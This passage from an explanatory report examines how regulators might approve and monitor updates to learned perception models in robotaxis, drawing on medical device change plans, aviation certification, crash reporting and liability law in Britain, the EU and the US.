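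Britain has begun to explore giving the supplier its own certificate. Tyres, glass and lamps already get separate approvals, so a carmaker can fit an approved tyre without having it tested again. In an October 2026 paper, the British government and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered treating a driving system as a separate technical unit under Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the benefits as independent audits of the supplier and fewer repeated assessments when the same system goes into several vehicles. This would be useful to a company such as Nuro, which fits its software to different cars.

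The paper also notes that the requirements are hard to split, that companies may withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility may become unclear. It therefore suggests shared requirements for safety management, with validation in the actual vehicle. A carmaker can tell from a tyre's size and load rating which vehicles it suits. A driving system approved on an SUV with strong brakes and six cameras would need an equally clear statement of which other vehicles it suits, which is hard to produce for a learned component. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European suppliers' association, welcomes the UN rules as a clearer path for products from perception systems to "lifecycle safety evidence". Suppliers may eventually sell the evidence along with the model.

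### Approving changes in advance: the medical model

US medical device law lets a manufacturer get some future changes approved before it makes them. Congress created this procedure in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

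In its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes each intended modification. The second is a protocol for how the company will gather data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set in advance, and release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they affect one another.

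Suppose a hospital uses software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software on more scans to reduce false alarms, provided that it still finds at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a reserved test set. The plan wouldn't cover a version that finds 94 per cent. It also wouldn't cover a version that detects tumours as well, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance also recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to "improve performance" in general would not follow this recommendation.

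This approach suits learned components better than the headlamp model does, because the authority decides on the rule for accepting new versions as well as on one version. Its quality then depends on the criteria. If a version that is too poor has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the company tries ten such versions with independent results, there is a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, chance that at least one passes. A plan therefore needs to limit attempts or require fresh test data, and somebody has to record the versions that failed.

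Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a plan accepts any version whose miss rate is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. After eight updates that each meet this criterion, a model that began by missing 4.0 per cent of cases could miss 5.6 per cent. Comparing each version with the one originally approved prevents this. Section 515C has a similar rule for manufacturers that seek clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one. They must use the existing device as it was before any changes under a plan, so a series of small modifications can't become the standard for the next product.

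A plan helps least with unexpected changes. If doctors discover that the software fails on scans from a new machine, the repair may fall outside the plan, and the company may need a new submission even when the repair is more urgent than the planned changes. This limit is inherent in advance approval, because the FDA could hardly approve a change that no one had described.

### Aviation: change is the exception

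Aviation authorities, by contrast, expect an approved design to stay the same unless someone justifies a change. Under US rules, a change to a type design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. Retraining a model that helps steer an aircraft could hardly count as a minor change, since its purpose would be to change how the aircraft operates.

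The rules also explicitly cover changes made by outsiders. A company making a major change to somebody else's aircraft, such as fitting a new navigation system, can apply for a supplemental type certificate and becomes responsible for that change. Makers of some standard equipment can get an approval for the article itself, but the installer needs a separate approval to fit it in a particular aircraft. The British paper would divide approval of driving systems in much the same way, with one certificate for the unit and a separate decision about the vehicle. The owner of a car with a Comma device made a comparable change at home, without a certificate for the combination.

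Strict rules on change did not prevent the 737 MAX accidents. Boeing obtained approval for the aircraft as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s, so reviewers concentrated on what was new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that authorities evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft. A robotaxi authority would make the same mistake if it reviewed a new perception model without checking how it affects the rest of the vehicle.

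Aviation regulators are still developing rules for learned components. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI, which cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not AI that acts on its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing while in use. The agency intends to gain experience with simpler uses first.

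Two standards organisations, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Its drafts cover models that engineers train before installation and then freeze. A frozen model can still be replaced, but each replacement is a change to an approved design. This avoids much of the robotaxi's difficulty, but it makes updates too rare for a company that wants to fix its perception system every quarter. Airlines can accept rare updates more easily because a trained crew is on board and air traffic control keeps the surroundings far more orderly than a city street.

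### Certifying uses and contexts

An authority could also leave the software question partly aside and change what the system may do. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2023) proposes a certificate that lists pairs, each made up of a use and a context in which that use is permitted. The authority adds and withdraws pairs as evidence arrives, instead of setting one fixed pass-or-fail examination.

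For the invented robotaxi, the first list might pair "carry passengers at up to 30 miles an hour" with "dry daylight downtown". If the evidence is good, the authority adds dusk, then rain. If a new perception model does worse at dusk, the authority removes the dusk pair and leaves the rest of the service running. With an all-or-nothing certificate, it must either tolerate the fault or take 1,000 cars off the road, which regulators are understandably slow to do.

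Dynamic certification might help in cases like Waymo's trouble with school buses. Under a certificate made of pairs, an authority could have excluded the streets around schools at the start and end of the school day until Waymo had shown that its repair worked. Waymo refused to make this exclusion itself. Permits already do something similar when they restrict a service to certain counties and speeds. Under dynamic certification, the restrictions would be finer, and the authority would expect to tighten them as well as loosen them.

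Finer restrictions need more evidence. Two speed limits, three kinds of light, dry or wet roads, and downtown or suburban streets make 24 combinations. The fleet drives 12.5 million miles with each perception model, or about 520,000 miles per combination if it divides them evenly. Under the testing formula, driving that distance without an injury crash supports only the claim that the crash rate in each combination is below one per 170,000 miles, compared with one per 4.2 million miles for the service as a whole. The authority would have to assume that some evidence from one combination applies to others, and an update can invalidate that assumption.

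The scheme also requires the car or the fleet company to recognise the context. Excluding heavy rain from a certificate has no effect unless one of them can tell when rain has become heavy. The authority also needs the evidence sorted by context, but different companies hold the information needed to sort it. The perception company knows which weather its test images show, and the fleet company knows where and when the cars drove.

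### One perception update under two sets of rules

Suppose the integrator holds the approval for the invented robotaxi, and the perception company delivers the quarterly model described earlier. The new model misses 3.0 per cent of pedestrians in the test set, down from 4.0 per cent, but 150 of its 300 misses are negative flips (pedestrians the old model detected). It also no longer reports pedestrians as 5 per cent closer than they are, as the old model did. The perception company reports only the lower miss rate in its summary, because nobody asked about the other two changes.

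Under the UN and EU rules, the update passes through several decisions, each of which depends on somebody's knowledge.

| Decision | Whose knowledge it depends on | What that party may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which other systems does the update affect? | Integrator | That the fleet company plans lens cleaning from confidence scores |
| Does the change affect the approval? | Integrator, then authority | That reported distances have shifted |
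| Does the safety case still hold? | Integrator | Which 150 pedestrians the new model newly misses |
| Has the update caused harm in use? | Integrator | Close calls that the fleet company did not record |

The distance error is the easiest of these to find. If the integrator tests the assembled software on scenes with measured distances, a 5 per cent shift in every estimate will be obvious. A competent auditor should therefore require this test for every new model.

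The flips are harder to find, because they appear only if the integrator's own test scenes contain similar pedestrians. The authority is even less likely to find them, because the integrator can truthfully report that the new model detects more pedestrians and that its regression tests found nothing wrong, which gives an official no obvious reason to ask for more. If the approval file describes the model only in general terms, the official may never be asked to consider the change.

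Suppose vehicle law had adopted the medical approach. At the first approval, the integrator submits a plan that permits retraining with the same sensors and categories. If the plan requires only that the miss rate not rise, the new model passes easily. Yet the update would raise unprotected misses from 160 to 210, as calculated earlier.

A better plan would also limit flips. The two models share 150 misses, and the integrator's precautions leave 60 of them unprotected. The total number of unprotected misses therefore stays at or below 160 only if the new model adds no more than 100 flips. A limit of 100 flips in 10,000 cases would stop this update, at least until the integrator had extended its precautions.

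But to choose that limit in advance, the integrator would have needed to know how many misses the two models would share and how well its precautions would cover them. The perception company could supply the first figure only after training the new model, and the second changes whenever the integrator adjusts its software. The plan could instead state the limit as a formula, calculated for each update from both companies' figures. The perception company would then have to share its results case by case, rather than only the usual summary of test scores.

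The plan would also have to describe how the perception company gathers its data and retrains the model, as the FDA asks of device makers in its guidance. The perception company would be following a protocol that another company had promised to a regulator. If it switched to a cheaper image vendor in the second year, its next model would not come from the approved process, even if it met every test criterion. The integrator would learn of the switch only if the contract required the perception company to report it, and the perception company might not know whether its vendor had started buying images from someone else.

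## Why does monitoring after deployment miss faults?

If the image vendor changes its sources without telling anyone, a resulting fault in the perception model may first appear on the road. The UN rules require the manufacturer to monitor its system there, and a careful manufacturer will catch many faults that way. But the evidence of a single fault is usually spread across several companies, and some of it is gone by the time anyone looks.

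### What each company can see

In the invented robotaxi service, evidence might reach the companies as follows.

| Evidence | Who receives it first | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor recordings | Fleet company, if the car saved them | What was in front of the car | How the model interpreted it |
| Model outputs | Integrator | What the model reported, and when | What was really there |
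| Braking and steering | Integrator and carmaker | Late or violent manoeuvres | Why the manoeuvre was late |
| Complaints | Fleet company | What a passenger or passer-by noticed | Software versions and exact timing |
| Crashes | Fleet company and police | The harm | What the model detected beforehand |

Only the perception company can retrain the model, but none of this evidence goes to it first. For example, a passenger might complain about a car that braked late and hard for a man pushing a wheelie bin at dusk. The fleet company checks the tyres and brakes, finds nothing wrong and refunds the fare. The integrator's log would show that the model detected the man half a second late, but the fleet company has no reason to ask for the log. The perception company might be able to tell from the pictures that its model misclassifies a man behind a bin as street furniture, but by then the car has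 recorded over them.

The cameras produce too many pictures to keep them all. If each car has six cameras that each take ten two-megapixel pictures a second, at three bytes a pixel, it produces about 1.3 terabytes an hour. The fleet would produce nearly 6,000 terabytes a day before compression. A company can instead save recordings only after triggers such as hard braking or a collision.

Triggers that save recordings of unusual events, such as hard braking, catch false alarms better than misses. If the model detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the car brakes hard and saves the recording. If it misses a real pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time, nothing unusual happens, so the car saves no recording. Engineers who tune the system on these recordings will see many unnecessary stops and few misses, so they may make the car less cautious than it should be.

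The data from Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, had similar gaps. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died. According to the NTSB (2026), Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the second about a month later, when investigators asked about it. Both cars could send data to Ford, but Ford's data programmes, designed to evaluate BlueCruise, did not transmit airbag deployments. The most detailed data sent from the San Antonio car ended five and a half minutes before the impact.

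NTSB investigators needed the companies' help to read the data stored in the cars. Without Ford's support, they could not have established whether BlueCruise was on. Ford, in turn, had to get a special tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system. The module that should have saved BlueCruise's data and camera images recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash, and the investigators could not find out why.

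### Rare faults in separate fleets

An operator that records every crash may still have too few to recognise a pattern. Take five operators that use the same perception model and each drive 50 million miles a year. The model has a fault that causes one crash per 100 million miles on average, and analysts raise an alarm if they see two similar crashes within a year. If the crashes are independent and their rate is constant, the Poisson formula gives the chance of two or more:

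chance of an alarm = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

Here m is the average number of such crashes in a year. For one operator m is 0.5, which gives a 9 per cent chance of an alarm. The chance that at least one of the five operators raises an alarm is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 per cent. If all five pool their crash records, m is 2.5 and the chance rises to 71 per cent. Pooling also cuts the average wait for a second crash from four years to less than ten months.

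These figures assume that every crash reaches the analysts. If only half reached the pool, its chance of raising an alarm would fall to 36 per cent, slightly below that of five separate operators who noticed all their own crashes.

Pooling also brings together more unrelated crashes, which can cause false alarms. Suppose that unrelated crashes of the same description happen once per 250 million miles, whether or not the model has the fault. In a year without the fault, the pool would have a 26 per cent chance of a false alarm, compared with an 8 per cent chance that at least one of the five operators would raise one separately. Waiting for three crashes instead of two would lower the pool's chance to 8 per cent as well. In a year with the fault, the pool would then raise an alarm 68 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for at least one of the separate operators. Much of the pool's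 lead in the simpler calculation therefore came from a threshold that allowed more false alarms. The pool still has the advantage that its alarm reaches all five operators, while an operator that raises one alone may not tell the others.

Mixed software versions divide the data further. Suppose all five operators change models every quarter and analysts count each version separately. The chance that two crashes caused by the fault occur under the same version within the year then falls from 71 to 43 per cent, even if every version has the fault. If only one version has it, the chance is 13 per cent. Analysts can combine the versions to get a larger sample, but they may then blame the current model for a fault that the last update removed. The operators may also use different driving software, so the same missed pedestrian could cause a crash in one fleet and a late stop in another.

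Privacy limits what the operators can share. Recordings show faces, number plates and where passengers live. An operator can blur the faces, but that may hide which way a pedestrian was looking. Exact times and places help analysts recognise when two reports describe the same crash, but they also help a stranger work out who was in the car.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Crashes are infrequent and reveal faults late, so engineers also look for signs of trouble in the model's input. A detector of unfamiliar input estimates whether a picture differs too much from those the model trained on. In one common design, engineers store the model's embeddings of its training pictures. On the road, the detector measures how far a new picture's embedding is from the nearest stored ones and flags the picture if the distance exceeds a limit.

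It is hard to set the limit above which a detector flags a picture as unfamiliar. If 1 per cent of ordinary pictures exceed the limit, a camera that takes ten pictures a second will trigger a false flag every ten seconds on average. To reduce that to one an hour, engineers need a limit that only one ordinary picture in 36,000 exceeds, and the detector will then miss many unfamiliar pictures. A fairly sensitive detector can still help a car choose which recordings to save, because a false flag then only uses some storage.

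*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses traffic signs to illustrate the limits of what a model has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is within it but may appear in too few training pictures for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A car can therefore stay within its approved conditions and still meet something its model cannot handle.

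The review treats all three signs as out of distribution in a broad sense, but a detector that measures distance from the training pictures would respond to them differently. It could well flag the Chinese sign and might flag the rare one. It would probably miss the last, because that sign was in the training data and the model learned the wrong answer.

The main faults the detector misses are wrong answers on familiar input. A pedestrian in a dark coat may closely resemble hundreds of training pictures, and the model can still miss her. Many negative flips may be of this kind, since an update can change the answer to a picture that resembles both versions' training data. The detector may also flag a van with a very strange paint job that the model recognises correctly.

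In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked mostly at the console and glanced at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, but the Ford's driver-monitoring system rated him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The NTSB had the record of his gaze, so the error may have come more from the rules for judging distraction than from the recognition of his eyes. Either way, a detector of unfamiliar images probably would not have flagged the scene, because a driver looking at a screen is very ordinary.

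A flag also does not identify the cause. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Their examples of causes include a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, heavier fog than the designers expected, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the system uses Fahrenheit. All three might produce similar flags, but in the invented service the carmaker would have to repair the mounting and the integrator would have to correct the units, while the fleet company could only keep the cars out of the fog.

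The perception company would normally have to build the detector, because it holds the training images and their embeddings. It would also have to adjust the detector for every new model. If the number of flags doubled after an update, the integrator could not tell from the count whether the streets had changed or only the detector had.

### Updating the safety argument from field data

Field data matter most when they can change a decision, such as whether to keep driving at dusk. A safety performance indicator links field data to such decisions by setting a limit on a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case. A measurement beyond the limit puts that claim in doubt. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence detections, can warn of a problem before anyone gets hurt, while lagging indicators, such as crashes, count harm that has already happened.

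Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn an indicator into a running measure of confidence. Their example is a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

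disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before use, the model found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Belief in the claim that it performs well enough is therefore 2,334 ÷ 2,442, or 0.956. Disbelief is 0.043 and uncertainty is 0.001. Herd and Heinemann add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be good enough to justify such a firm opinion.

During driving, a monitor examines ten pictures at a time and counts a failure whenever the model misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Three failures in ten give a belief of 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, and a disbelief of 0.25. If engineers added these counts to the original test results instead, belief would be 2,341 ÷ 2,452, or 0.955, almost the same as from the test results alone.

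The method therefore adds an immediate penalty, which moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the penalty moved a quarter of the belief, to match the disbelief of 0.25, belief would fall from 0.955 to about 0.72, then recover slowly as good results accumulated. Herd and Heinemann deliberately chose this penalty and acknowledge that it departs from an ordinary Bayesian update. The resulting belief works better as an alarm than as the probability that the claim is true.

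The monitor needs the true number of cones. In the experiment, the simulator supplied that number, but a car on a real road has no such source. An integrator could use later, closer views to check whether the model should have detected a cone earlier, but this would work only for cones the car eventually recognises.

The published procedure also counts a picture with no cones as a success. At ten pictures a second, an hour on an empty motorway would add 36,000 successes, and simply adding them up would raise belief from 0.956 to 0.997 without testing the model on a single cone. Engineers could easily fix this by ignoring such pictures. It is harder to allow for the similarity between pictures taken moments apart. The method assumes that separate groups of ten are independent, and Herd and Heinemann leave the correlation between them to future work.

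Someone must then act on the lower confidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a claim reopen automatically when its score falls below a limit such as 0.95. Engineers would then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and replace evidence according to its cost and importance for safety. So far the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment, which they illustrate with a robot that inspects a nuclear store. In the invented service, the integrator could reopen the claim about pedestrians at dusk on its own, but it would need the perception company to supply new evidence and the fleet company to change the hours of service.

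### Crash reporting in the United States

American operators and suppliers already send crash reports to one agency, NHTSA. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. After receiving 14 comments under docket NHTSA-2026-0529, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of reporting, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

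| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
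| Less damage, if the car was alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company has notice of the crash. The order covers 106 companies, including Lucid, Nuro, NVIDIA, Comma and the suppliers Bosch and Mobileye. A listed supplier is responsible for reporting crashes of any vehicle that contains its automated-driving equipment or software. But only one company has to report each crash, unless another has materially different information. This saves paperwork but usually leaves NHTSA with one company's account. A perception company that never received the recordings would have no different information to report.

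NHTSA receives the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and a written account of the crash, but companies may ask it to keep all three from the public. Outside analysts may therefore be unable to tell software versions apart and trace a fault to an update. The public files give the reporting company and the car's make, model and year, but the description in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* includes no entry for a component's supplier. If one perception model caused similar crashes at five operators, an outsider might not see that the reports were related.

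Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, argues that companies should rarely be allowed to withhold the account of a crash on a public road as confidential. It also objects that companies must report only crashes they have notice of, because a carmaker can avoid notice by not collecting the data. It wants the duty to report to cover any company technically able to monitor its vehicles. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, such as complaints and news reports, and kept the definition. That reply does not address crashes like the one in San Antonio, which Ford discovered by chance.

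Driver-assistance figures suggest that many crashes go unreported. The NTSB found that from July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Most of Tesla's reports began with data sent by the car. Tesla's system may also crash more often or get more use, but the NTSB doubts that these differences explain the whole disparity and concludes that driver-assistance crashes are probably underreported. Robotaxi reports should be more complete, because the cars usually record and transmit more data, and a company that runs its own fleet will normally notice a damaged car.

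Some commenters asked NHTSA to require companies to report near misses and total mileage, and to have the reports independently checked. NHTSA declined all three requests. It described the order as an early warning of defects, which it can follow with an investigation, and said that more data would add to the burden. Companies already spend an estimated two hours on each of about 9,600 reports a year. NHTSA's argument is strong for near misses, which companies define differently. It is weaker for mileage, since a robotaxi operator presumably knows how far its cars have driven, and without that number nobody can tell whether a fleet has many reports because it is dangerous or because it is large.

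NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which could reopen these questions. The regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget lists a separate NHTSA plan to identify measures that predict and track the safety of automated driving.

### Who should receive the data?

The perception company is well placed to combine reports about its own model, because it knows which version each operator has and can rerun the model on a recording and retrain it. The five operators could give it access through their contracts. But it would be judging its own product, and it could lose all five customers if it raised an alarm. The operators might also worry that recordings from their cars would help it improve a competitor's service.

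A neutral organisation would have less reason to ignore an alarm. Carmakers already share some data through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which includes NHTSA and nine carmakers, among them Ford, General Motors and Toyota. One of its studies measured how many new cars had particular driver-assistance features. Tesla did not take part, although it files most of the crash reports, so a voluntary pool can lack the company with the most data. A car's list of features is also much less sensitive than a list of the situations in which its model fails.

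The five operators could begin with a short record of each serious event, listing the versions of the perception model and driving software, the type of road user, the light and weather, and the car's speed. Each operator would also report its monthly mileage with each version. The neutral organisation could search these records for patterns without holding any pictures. If it found a pattern, the operators would give the perception company the relevant recordings. The operators would have to keep recordings long enough for this, and agree beforehand on what counts as the same kind of event. Even then, the pooled records would miss a pedestrian whom no component detected and no car hit.

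Unlike a voluntary pool, a regulator can compel companies to take part. NHTSA could come closest to such a pool by adding the perception supplier, the model version and mileage to its existing reports. It could then search for crashes involving the same model without publishing the supplier's name. But it would need analysts to do this every month, and it has chosen to keep the reports short.

Independent investigators need fewer records but much deeper access. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, they got most of their information because Ford had chosen to record it and agreed to help. A contract between an integrator and its suppliers could guarantee investigators the tools and keys to read every module, including those from suppliers that have gone out of business, but it could not recover data the car never saved. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation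 Mode* (2026) therefore recommends that NHTSA require new cars with such driver assistance to record when the system was on, what alerts it gave and which faults occurred, and to notify the manufacturer of any crash it must report.

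## Does making one party answerable solve the problem?

A complete recording of a crash can show which component failed, but not which company should pay for the injuries or change how it works. Lawmakers can simplify this by making one company answerable for the whole car. How much this helps depends on what that company is answerable for.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) breaks the question into statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", and distinguishes four meanings of "responsible". A company has causal responsibility if it helped cause an event, even in a minor way. It has role responsibility if it had a task or duty, and legal liability if a court can punish it or make it pay. It has moral responsibility if it could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result. It deserves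 blame if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care people expect.

One of these meanings often applies to a party when another does not. A fleet company that sends out a car at dusk helps cause the car's crash that evening, but may have done nothing wrong. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without being to blame for it.

Porter and colleagues start with causes, then add duties, liability and blame. They apply this to an imaginary accident in which a crewless cargo ship loses contact with its operator on shore and starts steering itself. Salt covers its poorly maintained cameras, its learned model fails to classify another ship in time, and several sailors die in the collision. Six parties had relevant legal duties, from the communications provider to the maker of the collision-avoidance system. The operator couldn't send a steering command, so isn't to blame for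 failing to steer the ship, but might be to blame for not warning the other crew. A lawyer for the families might prefer to sue over the cameras, because it would be much harder to trace the model's failure to somebody's decision, so the easiest claim to win may not concern the fault that most needs fixing.

Blame also tends to fall on the person nearest the accident, whom some researchers call a liability sink. After the Tempe crash, the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no criminal charge. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) proposes mapping everyone's duties during development, before anyone has a reason to shift the blame. A safety case can then record who had to reduce which risk, and a court can later use that record to judge whether they did so diligently.

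### The responsibility gap and the liability gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a responsibility gap, in which people helped to cause a harm but none had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. Ignorance excuses them only if it isn't negligent, so an integrator that never asked its supplier about known weaknesses could not plead ignorance.

They suggest narrowing this gap by having engineers, lawyers and other specialists discuss difficult cases during design, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. The group compares its judgements with its principles and revises both until they are consistent. This gives the manufacturer more control over what it specifies, but doesn't cover later events, such as a quarterly update.

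The liability gap concerns compensation. If a bus driver negligently injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can usually claim from the bus company without proving that the company itself was careless. This rule, called vicarious liability, applies only if the driver committed a legal wrong. Software isn't a legal person and can't commit one, so if the company replaces the driver with software, the pedestrian has to prove that the company was negligent or bring a claim against a manufacturer.

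Burton and colleagues found that claims against manufacturers did not close the gap in English law as it stood in 2019. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of negligence, but it probably covers software only when it comes in a physical form. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product. Both limits could apply to a perception model delivered over the internet every quarter. Burton and colleagues call for "tech neutrality", so that a company has no legal incentive to replace a worker with a machine.

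The two gaps need different remedies. The law can make a blameless company pay, and the company can insure itself against the cost. Punishing a company that could neither see nor stop a fault is much harder to justify.

### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain has dealt with much of the liability gap for road crashes. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable.

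The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires each approved self-driving vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity at all times. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally, and it must be competent and financially sound. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the entity is the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation.

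Even this law divides responsibility. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, the government can require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. In the invented robotaxi service, the integrator could be the authorised entity and the fleet company the licensed operator.

The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach, and can demand information from both companies. If either gives false safety information or withholds information the law requires, it commits a crime. An individual can face up to five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed an increased risk of an incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

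The perception company has neither role, so the power to demand information doesn't apply to it directly. It would commit an offence if it destroyed records to keep them from the government, but probably not if it simply never told the integrator about a weakness. The integrator therefore has a strong reason to ask, but the Act gives it no right to an answer.

In May 2026 the official text still showed these provisions as not in force. The government aims for full implementation in 2027, according to a September 2026 summary by Carrilho.

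### The EU's rules on AI suppliers

The EU's AI Act extends further up the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk AI system answers for it, but the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* also requires a written agreement between the provider and each company that supplies a part of the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. As CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out, the article covers suppliers of models and other components as well as the operators of high-risk systems. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

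The parties still have to negotiate what information is necessary. Article 25 is more specific when one company takes over another's system. If a hospital substantially modified high-risk software that flags bleeding on brain scans, it would become the provider. The original maker would have to tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, and give it targeted access for testing. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets these provisions as placing accountability on whoever controls the system.

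An integrator would benefit greatly from the same information about its perception model, but Article 25 will not apply to its robotaxi. Road vehicles and aircraft belong to a group of products that mostly remain under their own laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists the few articles that apply to this group, and Article 25 isn't one of them. Vehicle law will eventually adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but those articles don't cover supplier agreements either. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, so many warehouse robots will fall outside Article 25 too.

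The Act still covers high-risk medical devices. Its obligations for them begin on 2 August 2028, although the European Commission may limit these obligations where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, the obligations begin on 2 December 2027.

### The new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) applies to cars and treats software as a product. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after the 2026 deadline. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and Britain, which has left the EU, keeps its 1987 Act.

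An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the defect came from a component that the manufacturer integrated or allowed someone else to integrate, the component's maker is also liable, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The victim can claim the full amount from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other.

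A product is within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer installs a component or update, or authorises or consents to another company doing so. Control also continues while the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. These rules close much of the gap that Burton and colleagues found.

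Control in this legal sense differs from the technical control discussed earlier. An integrator that agrees to install a perception model legally controls the update, even if it could not undo the effect by changing its own software. The directive makes the company that gave permission liable, though a different company may have understood the risk.

The component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product. Suppose a car brakes late because the integrator's software still corrects for a distance error that the perception company's new model no longer makes. The perception company could argue that its model is now accurate and that the fault lies in the integrator's design.

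### The case for one answerable party

Victims benefit most from having a single answerable party. An injured pedestrian shouldn't have to find out which of five companies made a confidence score misleading while each blames the others. A single party also answers for faults that arise only from the interaction between components, when every supplier has delivered what it promised.

The rule can also help prevent crashes. A company that has to pay for every fault has a reason to demand test results, refuse doubtful updates and choose careful suppliers. If the law divided the cost into small shares, each company might leave the checking to the others. An authority also benefits from having one company to question and one authorisation to suspend.

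The answerable company may be blameless, but that is a weak objection to holding it liable. Vicarious liability already makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes, because employers chose to run the business and can spread the cost.

### The case for shared duties

Making a company pay for a fault doesn't enable it to prevent the fault. In the invented service, only the perception company can compare two versions of its model case by case, and only the fleet company can clean the lenses. If the integrator has all the duties, it may spend heavily on tests that reveal little, while the supplier skips a cheap check that would have found the fault.

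A company using an AI system may be unaware of risks that its suppliers have built into the system. For this reason, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, would divide duties according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

They would still hold the regulated user mainly responsible, so their proposal is closer to the British Act than it first appears. Their research, which Microsoft funded, is based on AI agents in areas such as finance and data protection, and they warn that it is hard to generalise from the rules for self-driving vehicles. But the robotaxi integrator has the same problem they describe.

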